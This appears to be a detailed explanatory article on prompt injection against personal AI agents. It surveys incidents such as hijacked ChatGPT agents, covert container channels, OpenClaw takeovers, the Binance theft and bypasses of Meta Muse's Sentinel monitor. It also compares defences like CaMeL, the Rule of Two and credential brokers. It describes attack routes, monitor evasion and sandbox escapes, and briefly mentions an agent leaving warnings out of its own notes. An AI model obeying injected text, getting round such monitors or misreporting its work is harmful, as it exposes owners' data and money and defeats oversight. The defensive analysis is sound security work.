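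Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reported that no abuse had been detected. The fix stopped attacks through the link, but designers face a harder problem. The text that hijacked the agent could also change the approval settings that should limit a hijacked agent.

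### A way out that no owner could have listed

Check Point Research, part of a security company, showed in September 2026 that data from a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT could leak even if ChatGPT had no permission to send anything. ChatGPT runs code in isolated containers, and those of different customers cannot communicate with each other. But they could all reach an internal service that supplies software packages, and code in one container could attach notes to items there that code in another could read. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes the report's description of these notes as "a shared clipboard between containers". Data too long for one note could be split across several.

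The attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's chat. The victim might paste in a stranger's prompt, open a shared conversation that contained the instruction, or use a customised version of ChatGPT with the instruction in its settings. When the victim then asked an ordinary question, ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, picked up the attacker's order from the package service, read the victim's Gmail and left the results where the attacker's own ChatGPT account could collect them.

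According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026), the attacker could get only what the session was allowed to access. With no connected apps, that would have been only the conversation. The victim could therefore have limited the damage by disconnecting Gmail, but could not have found or closed the hidden channel that carried the data out. OpenAI has shut down the service that Check Point's researchers used. Check Point warns that other assistants may have similar channels, but it demonstrated the attack only on ChatGPT.

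### MITRE's map of attack paths

Each of these demonstrations follows one attack path, while a map can show which steps many paths share. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, published such a map for OpenClaw in February as part of ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The map covers four cases from a ten-day period, including a poisoned skill on ClawHub and HiddenLayer's takeover through the heartbeat file.

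In another case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. Through them, the researcher could read credentials for connected apps and give the agent orders until the agent had full control of its container. In the fourth case, the victim only had to click a link to a malicious page. Within milliseconds, the page had changed OpenClaw's settings to turn off confirmations and leave the sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain the agent, and had run commands on the computer itself.

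Three steps recur across the cases: prompt injection, use of the agent's own tools, and changes to its settings. AgentForger also involves changes to settings. MITRE marked its countermeasures for changed settings and sandbox escapes as still under investigation, but suggested requiring human approval to counter data theft. A hijacked agent that can edit its own settings may be able to remove that requirement before it steals data.

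MITRE counted seven techniques new to its catalogue and gave each step on the map a maturity rating. Most are rated "demonstrated". Compromised supply chains and data sent out through an agent's tools are rated "realized", which means attackers have used these techniques in practice. But either rating can be based on a technique's use elsewhere, so "realized" does not mean that an OpenClaw owner lost anything that way. The map also describes OpenClaw as of early February, and the software has changed a great deal since.

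### What have people actually lost?

Confirmed losses are much rarer than demonstrations. The GitHub, Okta, AgentForger and Check Point cases were all tests. The clearest confirmed loss is probably the draining of Grok's wallet, because an agent with authority over the money moved it on a stranger's instruction. Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims of ClawHub's malicious skills. A thief who copied somebody's mail through an agent would leave few signs, so a lack of reported victims is weak evidence that there are none.

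The largest theft involving an AI tool is also the hardest to interpret. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, which rejected the accusation. A day later, Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi saw "no sign AI was used here" (The National, *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026). On 3 November, Binance published a preliminary report that listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques (The National, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, 2026).

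The attack took more than four months, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026):

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer who worked on Binance's wallets installed a tampered program. Binance replaced his computer and credentials, but the attackers had learned his role and who his colleagues were. |
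| September | Attackers posing as recruiters got a second engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. |
| 20 October | From the second engineer's computer, they used an internal AI tool to take control of the computers of the first engineer and a third. |
| 29 October | With the first engineer's credentials and a permission they had found on the third computer, they ran a program that started the withdrawals. |

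The AI tool therefore accounts for one step, though an important one, since it took the attackers from an ordinary employee's computer to the wallet team's computers. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool. The press accounts do not explain what the flaw was, or whether the attackers tricked the tool or just used it from a computer that already had access. If they just used it, the tool would have been no different from any other remote administration program.

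Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, considers the tool the new element in the attack, but thinks the other steps, from the fake recruiter to the overly broad permission, did not need a language model (UA.News, *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*). Attackers that patient might well have found another way to the wallet team, so it would be wrong to count the $6.3 billion as damage done by an AI agent. The tool also belonged to a company and was not a personal agent with somebody's mail and shopping accounts.

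The theft is better evidence about how far the damage can spread and how much of it can be reversed. Binance replaced its credentials in June, but the attackers still had what they had learned about its staff, and in October they took over the same engineer's computer. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) reports that the attackers emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, in four minutes and could still move some funds after Binance had halted withdrawals. Binance said that about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted. It promised to cover customers' losses, so most of the harm fell on the company.

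Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals, and no wallet key leaked. Magalhaes pointed out that a secure key is little help once attackers control the software allowed to use it. The same applies to a personal agent whose passwords are hidden from its model, because an attacker who can make the agent place an order doesn't need to see the shop password.

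## Can an agent be built so that strangers' text cannot direct it?

To keep an attacker from steering an agent, a developer can filter what the agent reads, limit what it can do after reading it, or fix the agent's plan before it reads anything. Filters give the weakest assurance because they have to recognise each attack. A fixed plan gives the strongest assurance, but the agent completes fewer tasks.

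### Filters and detectors

A filter checks incoming text before the agent acts on it. Some are classifiers that estimate how likely a message is to contain an injection, and others rewrite the text to remove any instructions. A developer can add a filter to an existing agent without redesigning it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a simple rewriting filter was at least as secure as more elaborate defences and used far fewer input tokens.

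In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) accept that filters make attacks harder, since the attacker has to fool two models instead of one. But no filter can guarantee that it will catch every attack. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called catching 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in security, because attackers look for the 1% that gets through.

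If an agent encountered 11 malicious Moltbook posts a day, a filter that missed 1% of them at random would let one through about every nine days. Real misses aren't random, though, and an attacker who finds wording that passes can reuse it.

A detector can also flag an attack too late. The security company Salt Labs tested hidden instructions on Manus, an AI agent connected to Gmail, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus recognised the first instruction as malicious and told the owner, but the researchers concluded that it had been trying to follow the instruction until a security check interrupted it.

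They then disguised their text in several ways, eventually using JSFuck, an obscure way of writing JavaScript with very few different characters. Manus ran the code on its server, apparently while trying to decode the text, and warned the owner only afterwards. The test code was harmless, and Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which led to a fix. A check on the action, such as a ban on running emailed code, would have blocked the attack even if the disguise went undetected.

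### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent without supervision have at most two of these three properties in any session:

- It reads untrusted text.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs to read untrusted text, access private data and communicate externally should have a person approve its actions, or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam containing instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer could prevent this attack by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, giving it no real private data, or letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

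An OpenClaw agent with a mailbox and a Moltbook account has all three properties and often runs unattended. The owner could split the work into separate sessions, but that helps only if the agent doesn't carry notes between them. Otherwise, a line planted in a memory file would bring untrusted text into the session that has the mailbox. Trusting known senders has a similar weakness, because an email worm like Morris II arrives from a colleague's assistant.

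The rule also does not prevent every harm. It lets an agent with no private data read strangers' posts and publish its own, so an attacker could still use that agent to spread a scam. Meta lists spam and misinformation among the problems the rule does not solve, and acknowledges that the rule fits poorly with background agents, where asking a person is disruptive. For such cases, Meta said it would research oversight agents, like the one that now checks Muse's actions.

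### Two models instead of one

In a stricter design, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads anything untrusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to the boss. The assistant first commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can alter the contents of the email.

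In April 2023, Willison proposed a more flexible version, now known as the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model receives the owner's request and can use tools, but untrusted text goes only to a quarantined model, which has no tools. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the privileged model receives only a placeholder for the summary. It can instruct the software to display the summary, and the software then replaces the placeholder with the text without passing that text to the privileged model.

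Google DeepMind researchers found a gap in this pattern. Suppose an owner asks the agent to send Bob a document, and some meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The quarantined model has to extract the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model will then carry out the plan the owner wanted but send the document to the wrong address, without seeing the change.

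### How CaMeL works

The researchers' own system, CaMeL (2025), closes the gap by keeping track of where each piece of data came from. Willison and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the owner's request and a description of the tools, then writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. It never reads the owner's mail or any stranger's text.
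2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a rule checks the tool, the data going into it and the labels, and either allows the call or blocks it. The software can then ask the owner about a blocked call.

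In Bob's case, a label shows that the address came from the notes. If the rule for sending documents accepts only addresses the owner already trusts, the interpreter stops and asks the owner. It doesn't need to detect tampering in the notes.

The labels for readers also prevent leaks when there is no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer some email. Priya has sent Alex unpublished sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. A reply based on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

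{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the result, so the agent can't send him the reply without Alex's approval.

### Fewer attacks, fewer finished tasks

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a separate run in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's rival design, also called SecureClaw, still lets the model choose each step after seeing the last result. It completed 59 of the tasks, and a small share of attacks succeeded.

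The drawbacks depend heavily on the model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents that divide up a task. They gave each agent CaMeL's separation but no rules for tool calls, and ran 949 attacks on each model in each setup.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
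|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 87% | 73% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, possibly because they looked like a test, so its task figures cover only the other 45. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced Fable 5's completion rate from 88% to 67% and GPT-5.5's from 88% to 82%.

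Most failures happened because the privileged model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If Bob turns out to have asked for two documents, an ordinary agent can fetch the second, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already allows for it. Some requests don't fit the design at all, such as an instruction to do whatever a colleague's latest email asks.

The rules for tool calls further reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with the rules switched on. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules. Loose rules let more attacks through, while strict ones produce so many approval requests that owners may start agreeing without reading them.

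CaMeL also uses about three times as many tokens as an undefended agent. *CapLite* (2026) measured 93,700 tokens per task with CaMeL and 28,000 without a defence. Willison points out that the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the one that writes the program. It could run on the owner's computer, so the company providing the larger model would never receive the owner's mail.

### Leaks and repairs

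CaMeL's structure protects the agent without requiring a model to resist persuasion. But this protection covers only what the labels and the separation cover, and researchers have found gaps in both.

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, all the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, the researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The instruction never reached the coordinator's privileged model, but the coordinator's program pasted the database text into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, after which no attack succeeded.

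The labels can also miss a leak. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable only if a bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. The unchanged value still reveals that the balance is high, and a later step can send it out. A privileged model that never reads hostile text is unlikely to write such a program, but the flaw means CaMeL can't guarantee that its labels catch every leak. Their replacement has computer-checked proofs that its labels follow data correctly. In their banking tests, the injection failed in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

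An attacker can also make the program take a branch that it already contains. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a plan must allow for many situations, such as a cookie notice covering a web page. An advertisement designed to look like a cookie notice could then get the agent to click on it and visit the attacker's site. The agent would be following its plan but misreading the screen. The adapted CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

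CaMeLoT checks a program before it runs, rather than at each tool call as CaMeL does. It works through the program's possible paths and, if one breaks a rule, returns that path to the privileged model, which can then repair the program. CaMeLoT also tracks which tools the program has already used, so it could enforce a rule against publishing anything after opening the mailbox. It could do this before the agent had read any messages, by rejecting a program that broke the rule. Because the check has to simplify loops, it may reject some safe programs.

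Other successors aim to use fewer tokens. CapLite, designed for small models, uses 17,100 per task. In its own tests, CapLite let no attacks through, while CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935.

### From research to products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced a related system, FIDES, in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels everything the agent reads as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private, then checks the labels before each tool call. By default it also hides untrusted text from the main model and passes it to a quarantined one.

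The coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI has an experimental version of the same checks. They would stop the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, in which a public bug report made an agent publish details from private repositories. Once the agent has read both the untrusted report and the private files, the checks block it from posting publicly without approval.

These checks depend on correct labels. If a developer forgets to label a data source in the Agent Framework, FIDES treats its contents as trusted and public. Once untrusted text enters the main model's context, everything the agent does afterwards counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text.

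### "Reply to comments on my post"

The potter whose agent published the dates she would be away could give the same job to CaMeL. She asks it to reply to the comments on her latest post, and the privileged model writes something like this:

```
post = get_latest_post()
for comment in get_comments(post):
    reply = quarantined_model("Write a short, friendly reply", post, comment)
    publish_reply(comment, reply)
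```

The quarantined model reads the hostile comment and may be completely taken in, but that has limited consequences.

| What a hostile comment asks for | What happens |
|---|---|
| Open her email or calendar | The program has no such step, and the quarantined model has no tools |
| Include private information in the reply | The quarantined model has only the post and the comment, both already public |
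| Send the reply somewhere else | The program has already fixed where each reply goes |
| Add a link, an insult or a promise | The words can appear in the reply |

The first three protections hold no matter how persuasive the comment is. In this program, the plan alone provides them, because no private data goes into the reply.

The labels matter if she also asks the agent to check her calendar when someone wants to know when the studio is open. Any comment asking about opening times can then trigger the step that opens the calendar. If the comment is hostile, the quarantined model might receive it along with her calendar and write out every date. But the calendar is labeled as readable only by her, and the reply inherits that label. Under a rule that only public information may go into a public reply, the software would send her the draft for approval instead of publishing it.

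She would probably get tired of approving every answer about opening hours. The program could instead ask for a single yes or no, such as whether the studio is open on Saturday, and a rule could let that answer through. FIDES has an optional exception like this for answers with few possible values, because they carry little information. Someone could still learn about her movements by asking about one day after another.

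### Why strangers can still influence the words

A better version of CaMeL could not remove the limitation in the last row of the table, because a reply has to depend on the comment it answers. Noninterference, the strictest standard for this kind of security, requires that changing the untrusted text make no difference to what the agent does or writes, so an agent that met this standard would post the same reply under every comment.

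A rule against untrusted text in public replies would not help either, because it would block every reply that inherits the untrusted label of the comment, and every reply does. In Microsoft's example code, the rule for changing files rejects untrusted text, but the rule for posting comments checks only that the text is public.

Developers can limit how much strangers' text affects what an agent posts. If the potter approves eight standard replies and the model only chooses among them, a comment can affect only which one is posted, which is three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3). A hostile comment might make the agent choose the wrong reply, such as a cheerful thank-you for an insult, but it couldn't add a link. This would work for a shop that answers the same few questions, but not for an agent whose owner wants it to hold conversations. Software can also limit the length of free-form replies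 or remove links from them, but a short reply without a link can still falsely promise a refund in the owner's name.

An agent's reply can do serious damage even if the agent does nothing else. The reply that led to Grok's wallet being drained contained no private data, and posting it needed only permission to reply, so CaMeL would have allowed it. Bankrbot then obeyed the reply, which is the same weakness that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents. Their fix requires both agents to keep instructions and data apart, and a developer can't count on that because any agent that reads the site may see a public reply.

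### Does every agent need enforced separation?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and enforce security outside the model. All 11 attacks on real agents that the paper examines moved information somewhere it should not have gone. The researchers expect that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Microsoft agrees that security can't depend only on measures that work most of the time.

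The case for relying on better-trained models and monitoring is mostly practical. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL lowered its task completion rate by about 13 percentage points with no measurable benefit. That loss would not be worthwhile for an owner whose agent only summarises news or drafts messages for them to send, because the harm from an occasional successful injection may be small and the owner can correct it.

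But those were fixed attacks from an existing benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking the zero to mean that attackers who adapt would also fail. Willison also advises against relying on model training where an attack could do irreversible damage.

Enforcement can miss attacks because someone has to foresee what to forbid. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but allowed ping, a command for testing a connection, without approval. An attacker could hide stolen keys in the address that the agent asked ping to look up. Even a correctly enforced rule may not match what the owner meant, and the problem of turning an ordinary request into exact permissions remains unsolved.

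Developers combine these approaches. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines* describes how Anthropic uses isolated environments, limits on network traffic, classifiers, and instructions to the model. Anthropic still had incidents, including some in which data left through approved websites.

Enforced separation is most valuable where an agent can both reach private data and publish. It also suits routine jobs, where the privileged model can plan the steps in advance and the owner loses little usefulness. Training and monitoring matter more for open-ended work and for the wording of public replies, which separation leaves to the model's judgment. A well-trained model may decline to repeat a scam link or an insult even when a commenter asks for it, but the owner has no guarantee that it will.

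## How can an owner give access without giving away the account?

Few owners can rebuild an agent to separate instructions from data, as CaMeL does, but every owner decides which accounts to connect and under what conditions. Those choices limit what an attacker can do after deceiving the agent. A provider can add protections outside the model. Meta has described Muse's protections in unusual detail, and researchers have since broken several of them.

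### What each limit stops

In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix recommends giving each agent only the data and access its job requires, and enforcing those limits through the account the agent runs under. An owner can limit access in several ways, but each leaves something an attacker can use.

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves |
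|---|---|---|
| A separate account for the agent | Reading the owner's mailbox or resetting the owner's passwords | Misuse of anything the owner forwards to it or shares with it |
| A token with few permissions | Actions outside the list, such as sending mail with a read-only token | Harmful use of the permitted actions |
| A short-lived token | Use of a stolen token after it expires | Anything the agent does while the token is valid |
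| Drafts that only the owner can publish | Posts the owner would have rejected | Bad drafts that the owner approves without reading |
| A spending limit | Losses above the limit | Unwanted purchases below it |
| An isolated computer | Access to files and logins on the owner's own machine | Misuse of the connected accounts |
| Checks on outgoing traffic | Data sent to unapproved addresses | Data sent through approved sites |
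| Logs | Nothing directly, though they help the owner find and repair damage | The damage already done |
| Revocation | Further use of the credential | Copied data and any other access the attacker has set up |

Giving the agent a separate account usually limits the damage most. Suppose the consultant whose accounts formed a graph gave her agent its own email address and forwarded only the messages she wanted it to handle. Her password-reset links would still go to her own mailbox, which the agent couldn't open. A stranger could still write to the agent, but could get only the messages she had forwarded. If she automatically forwarded all her mail, the agent would receive the reset links too, and the separate account would give her almost no protection.

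Short-lived tokens protect well against theft but poorly against injection. An agent that works for two minutes in every 30 needs a valid token for only 96 minutes a day, so a thief who copies one will usually find it expired. But an injected instruction takes effect while the agent is reading, when the token is valid.

Limiting an agent to drafts works only if its credential can't publish, and a permission may allow more than the owner expects. Gmail's permission for managing drafts, for example, also lets a program send them. An owner who wants a firm limit has to read what the permission covers or have the agent write its drafts in a document that isn't connected to the mailbox.

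A spending limit needs a cap on total spending as well as on each purchase. With only a $50 cap per purchase, a hijacked agent that bought something every half hour could spend $2,400 in a day. Muse can pay with one-time cards from Link, a service of the payment company Stripe. If a shop leaks the number of such a card, nobody can reuse it, but the card does not protect the owner if Muse buys the wrong thing.

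*Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends sending all of an agent's outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program the agent can't bypass, and blocking every address the owner hasn't allowed. The guide suggests first recording which addresses the agent normally contacts, then using that record to build the list of allowed addresses. It also warns that such a list won't stop data theft on its own. An agent that is allowed to post on GitHub or Moltbook can publish private data there without contacting any new address.

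Logs are useful only if the agent can't rewrite them. One suggestion in IT Brew is to have agents save their outputs in a plain text file at each stage of a task. That helps with ordinary mistakes, but Walsh's OpenClaw agent left its warnings out of its notes, and an agent under an attacker's control could leave out much more. A record kept by the proxy or the connected service is better evidence.

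An owner who suspects an attack is safest revoking the token at the service that issued it, because deleting the agent or its app may leave the token valid. The owner also has to look for changes the attacker made while the token worked, such as a new recovery address, a mail-forwarding rule or a line added to the agent's memory.

### Using a password without seeing it

A credential broker holds the real password or token and uses it on request, so the model never receives it. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a simple version for agents that run in an isolated environment. The agent sends a request to GitHub without a key. A proxy outside the environment recognises the address, adds the key and forwards the request. The agent receives only GitHub's response, so no prompt can make it reveal the key.

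In Okta's tests, attackers got a refresh token out of an OpenClaw agent. With a broker, the agent would have held no token for them to steal. A broker that adds each key only to requests for the right address also protects against fake login pages, because a site with a similar name would never receive the key.

Hiding the credential from the agent doesn't prevent misuse, because the attacker never needs to see it. If an injected comment makes the agent ask GitHub to publish a private file, the proxy adds the key as usual and GitHub accepts the request. The proxy becomes another confused deputy, misled by the agent. Hiding the credential still helps somewhat, since the attacker can act only while the agent is running and under the attacker's control. But during that time the agent can do everything the credential permits, such as reading an entire mailbox.

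The broker has to check what a request does, as well as where it is going, to limit misuse. Cloudflare's proxy can change or cancel any request, so a sufficiently skilled owner could set it to let the agent read GitHub issues but block every attempt to publish. Such rules get harder to write as the agent's work becomes more varied.

### How Meta designed Muse

Tarek Sheasha, a vice-president in Meta's AI division, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack. He describes Muse as it was at launch.

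Each user has a virtual machine, a simulated computer closed to other people's agents. Muse works inside a container, a walled-off part of that machine with its own files and limited powers. A program with full administrator rights inside the container has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. Meta expects the container to process hostile text, so it keeps the more sensitive data and the security services elsewhere on the machine. One of those services uses separate models to inspect the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to detect injections.

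The credential broker is also outside the container. According to AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*, Muse works with surrogates that stand in for the real passwords and tokens. The system swaps in the real credential only when a request leaves the machine. Meta (2026) says this covers even passwords that people type into Muse's browser.

Every request that Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, makes to the outside world passes through a monitor called Sentinel, which Muse can't override. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. They also get a record of what Muse has done and plans to do.

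Vellum, which sells a competing agent, adds that Sentinel tracks whether a program inside the container has taken in untrusted content. If it has, Muse must ask its owner before contacting the outside world. This rule is close to Meta's Rule of Two and would stop many injections even if the model were fooled. Muse would also have to ask very often, since most errands involve reading something a stranger wrote. Muse did not ask Matt Robb before giving out his address, so either he had granted standing permission for such replies or Sentinel's rule had exceptions.

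Muse's users also have to trust Meta. AI Central points out that only company policy keeps Meta's employees out of users' machines, with no encryption to enforce it. Meta promised a version for later in 2026 in which only the user holds the key. That would protect users from Meta's employees, but injected instructions would be just as effective, because the agent still has to read the data to do its job.

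### What researchers got past

Meta pays outside researchers up to $300,000 for reporting flaws in Muse, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports that by 2 November Meta had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 submissions. These totals show that people were looking hard for flaws, but they don't measure how many remain.

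The largest reward was for a flaw unrelated to AI. About four months before the launch, Meta's test machines accepted any request that carried a particular label, because Meta assumed that only local software could add it. After a change to the network, requests from outside received the label too, and a researcher could read employees' conversations and access tokens. Meta shut down the service. Another serious flaw lasted almost until release. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that a user could have broken out of the virtual machine and might have reached sensitive internal databases at Meta.

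Two of the smaller rewards are more relevant to someone with a connected mailbox. A researcher earned one of them, worth $90,000, by showing that a web page could imitate the messages of Muse's own browsing tool and get the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. No credential leaked, so a broker couldn't have prevented this misuse. Meta says its classifiers now catch the original attack and 100 variations, but an attacker would try others. eWEEK notes that nobody outside the company has checked Meta's claim and that Meta gave no rate of false alarms.

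The other $90,000 finding was that specially formatted text got past the filter Muse uses to remove one-time passcodes from emails. The filter is presumably there to keep the agent from using the codes to log in to other accounts. An owner whose accounts send login codes by email can't rely on it to keep the agent out of them.

On 21 September the security researcher Patrick Wardle published a flaw in Muse's Mac app. Malware already on the Mac could change a hidden setting so that Muse sent the attacker its dictation traffic and the token that controls the agent (Columbus, 2026, *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*). Wardle used that token to get the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona. Meta removed the setting within a day and described the risk as low because an attacker first needs malware on the computer. But ClawHavoc did put malware on Macs,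 and a thief could have used the flaw to take control of the agent as well as stealing saved passwords.

### The link and the "allow" button

Later that week, The Information reported a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including the emails and files on it. Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2 in an internal report. The Straits Times describes this as the third-highest of five levels, while Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* calls it the second-highest. A Meta spokesperson said this rating was a mistake and that the company had lowered it to SEV-3.

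The attacker had to get a user to ask Muse to summarise or process a link to a compromised page. The user then had to select "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice. Meta responded by making its warnings clearer and more prominent.

The extra click is a fair reason for a lower rating, because it gives the user a chance to stop. But the user had asked for a summary of that page and had to get past the prompt to see it, and many people in that position would click. A clearer warning will help some of them. The others remain exposed unless Meta has also closed the route from the page to the machine, and the press accounts don't establish that it has.

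### From a web page to the stored credentials

In November the security researchers NebuSec published a chain of flaws that got through Muse's main defences one after another. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describes the steps:

1. The researchers had Muse export a malicious web page as a document. Muse used the Chromium browser for this, and the page exploited it to run the researchers' code inside the container.
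2. A weakness in how Sentinel handled outgoing requests let that code send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server. The code could also change them.
3. Flaws in Linux, the machine's operating system, let the researchers leave the container and take full control of the user's virtual machine.
4. From there they could read the stored login credentials and send out data without Sentinel's restrictions.

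The first two steps alone would have been serious, because an attacker who can rewrite what Muse remembers about its owner could plant a false address or a standing order. The container was still working as intended at that point. The last two steps exposed the real credentials to theft, which the broker was mainly meant to prevent.

Muse's broker and Sentinel are separate from the agent but run on the same machine. A container shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in that core can give an attacker access to what is inside and outside the container. If the credentials had been on a different computer, researchers with full control of the user's machine could have requested actions but not copied the passwords. A second computer costs more and adds a network connection to protect.

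NebuSec did not reach other users' machines or the system that runs them, so the attack would have had to succeed separately against each victim. Meta had fixed all the flaws before publication, and there is no evidence that anyone used them. Because Muse runs in Meta's cloud, the fixes reached every user automatically, whereas an OpenClaw owner has to install each update.

Muse's design still looks safer than storing tokens in a readable settings file. NebuSec needed a browser flaw, a Sentinel flaw and Linux exploits to get credentials from Muse, while HiddenLayer took credentials from OpenClaw with one script. But NebuSec used an automated system to develop the Linux exploits, so the expertise needed for such an attack may be getting easier to obtain.

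### How carefully do people approve?

Human approval is supposed to catch what the other limits miss. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests. The company also reports that people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them.

If nearly all requests are reasonable, an attentive user will approve nearly all of them, so the 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better test would insert a few harmful requests and count how many people refused them. Anthropic's second observation is more worrying than the 93%, and it fits ordinary experience with cookie notices.

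An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and makes two requests each time would send its owner 96 a day. If a hostile request appeared once a month, the owner would have to recognise it among almost 2,900 others.

Many owners avoid permission questions by choosing "Always Allow", as Invariant Labs observed among Claude Desktop users. But a choice made for a harmless request also applies to later, riskier ones. An owner who always allows an agent to post on GitHub after seeing a sensible bug report has also approved a later post containing a private file. Each permission should be limited to a particular repository or recipient, a maximum amount, and a set period. Muse's permissions can be that narrow, but the owner has to choose those limits.

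Meta's executives told Axios that frequent approval requests could lead users to approve by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks continue once the user has authorised them. Anthropic has built a mode for Claude Code that approves safer actions automatically. Microsoft recommends controls the agent can't reach, and authority that is granted for one task and expires when the task ends. It argues that having the most approval gates doesn't make a platform the safest.

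Owners who get fewer approval requests have more time for each, but a request is only useful if it gives them enough information to decide. Adwave, an advertising company with its own agents, puts one decision on each approval card, along with the reason and the projected effect. If untrusted content has influenced a risky action, Adwave adds a warning and asks for approval even when a standing permission would normally cover the action. It saves less urgent decisions for a daily summary.

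The weak part of such a card is the reason. If the model writes it, an attacker who has deceived the model may have supplied the words. Ordinary software should fill in the rest of the card from the actual request. For the potter whose agent was about to publish her dates away, a useful request would show:

| On the request | In her case |
|---|---|
| The exact text | The full reply, including each date |
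| Who can read it | Anyone on the site |
| The account it comes from | Hers |
| Where the information came from | Her private calendar |
| What prompted the action | A comment from an account she doesn't know |
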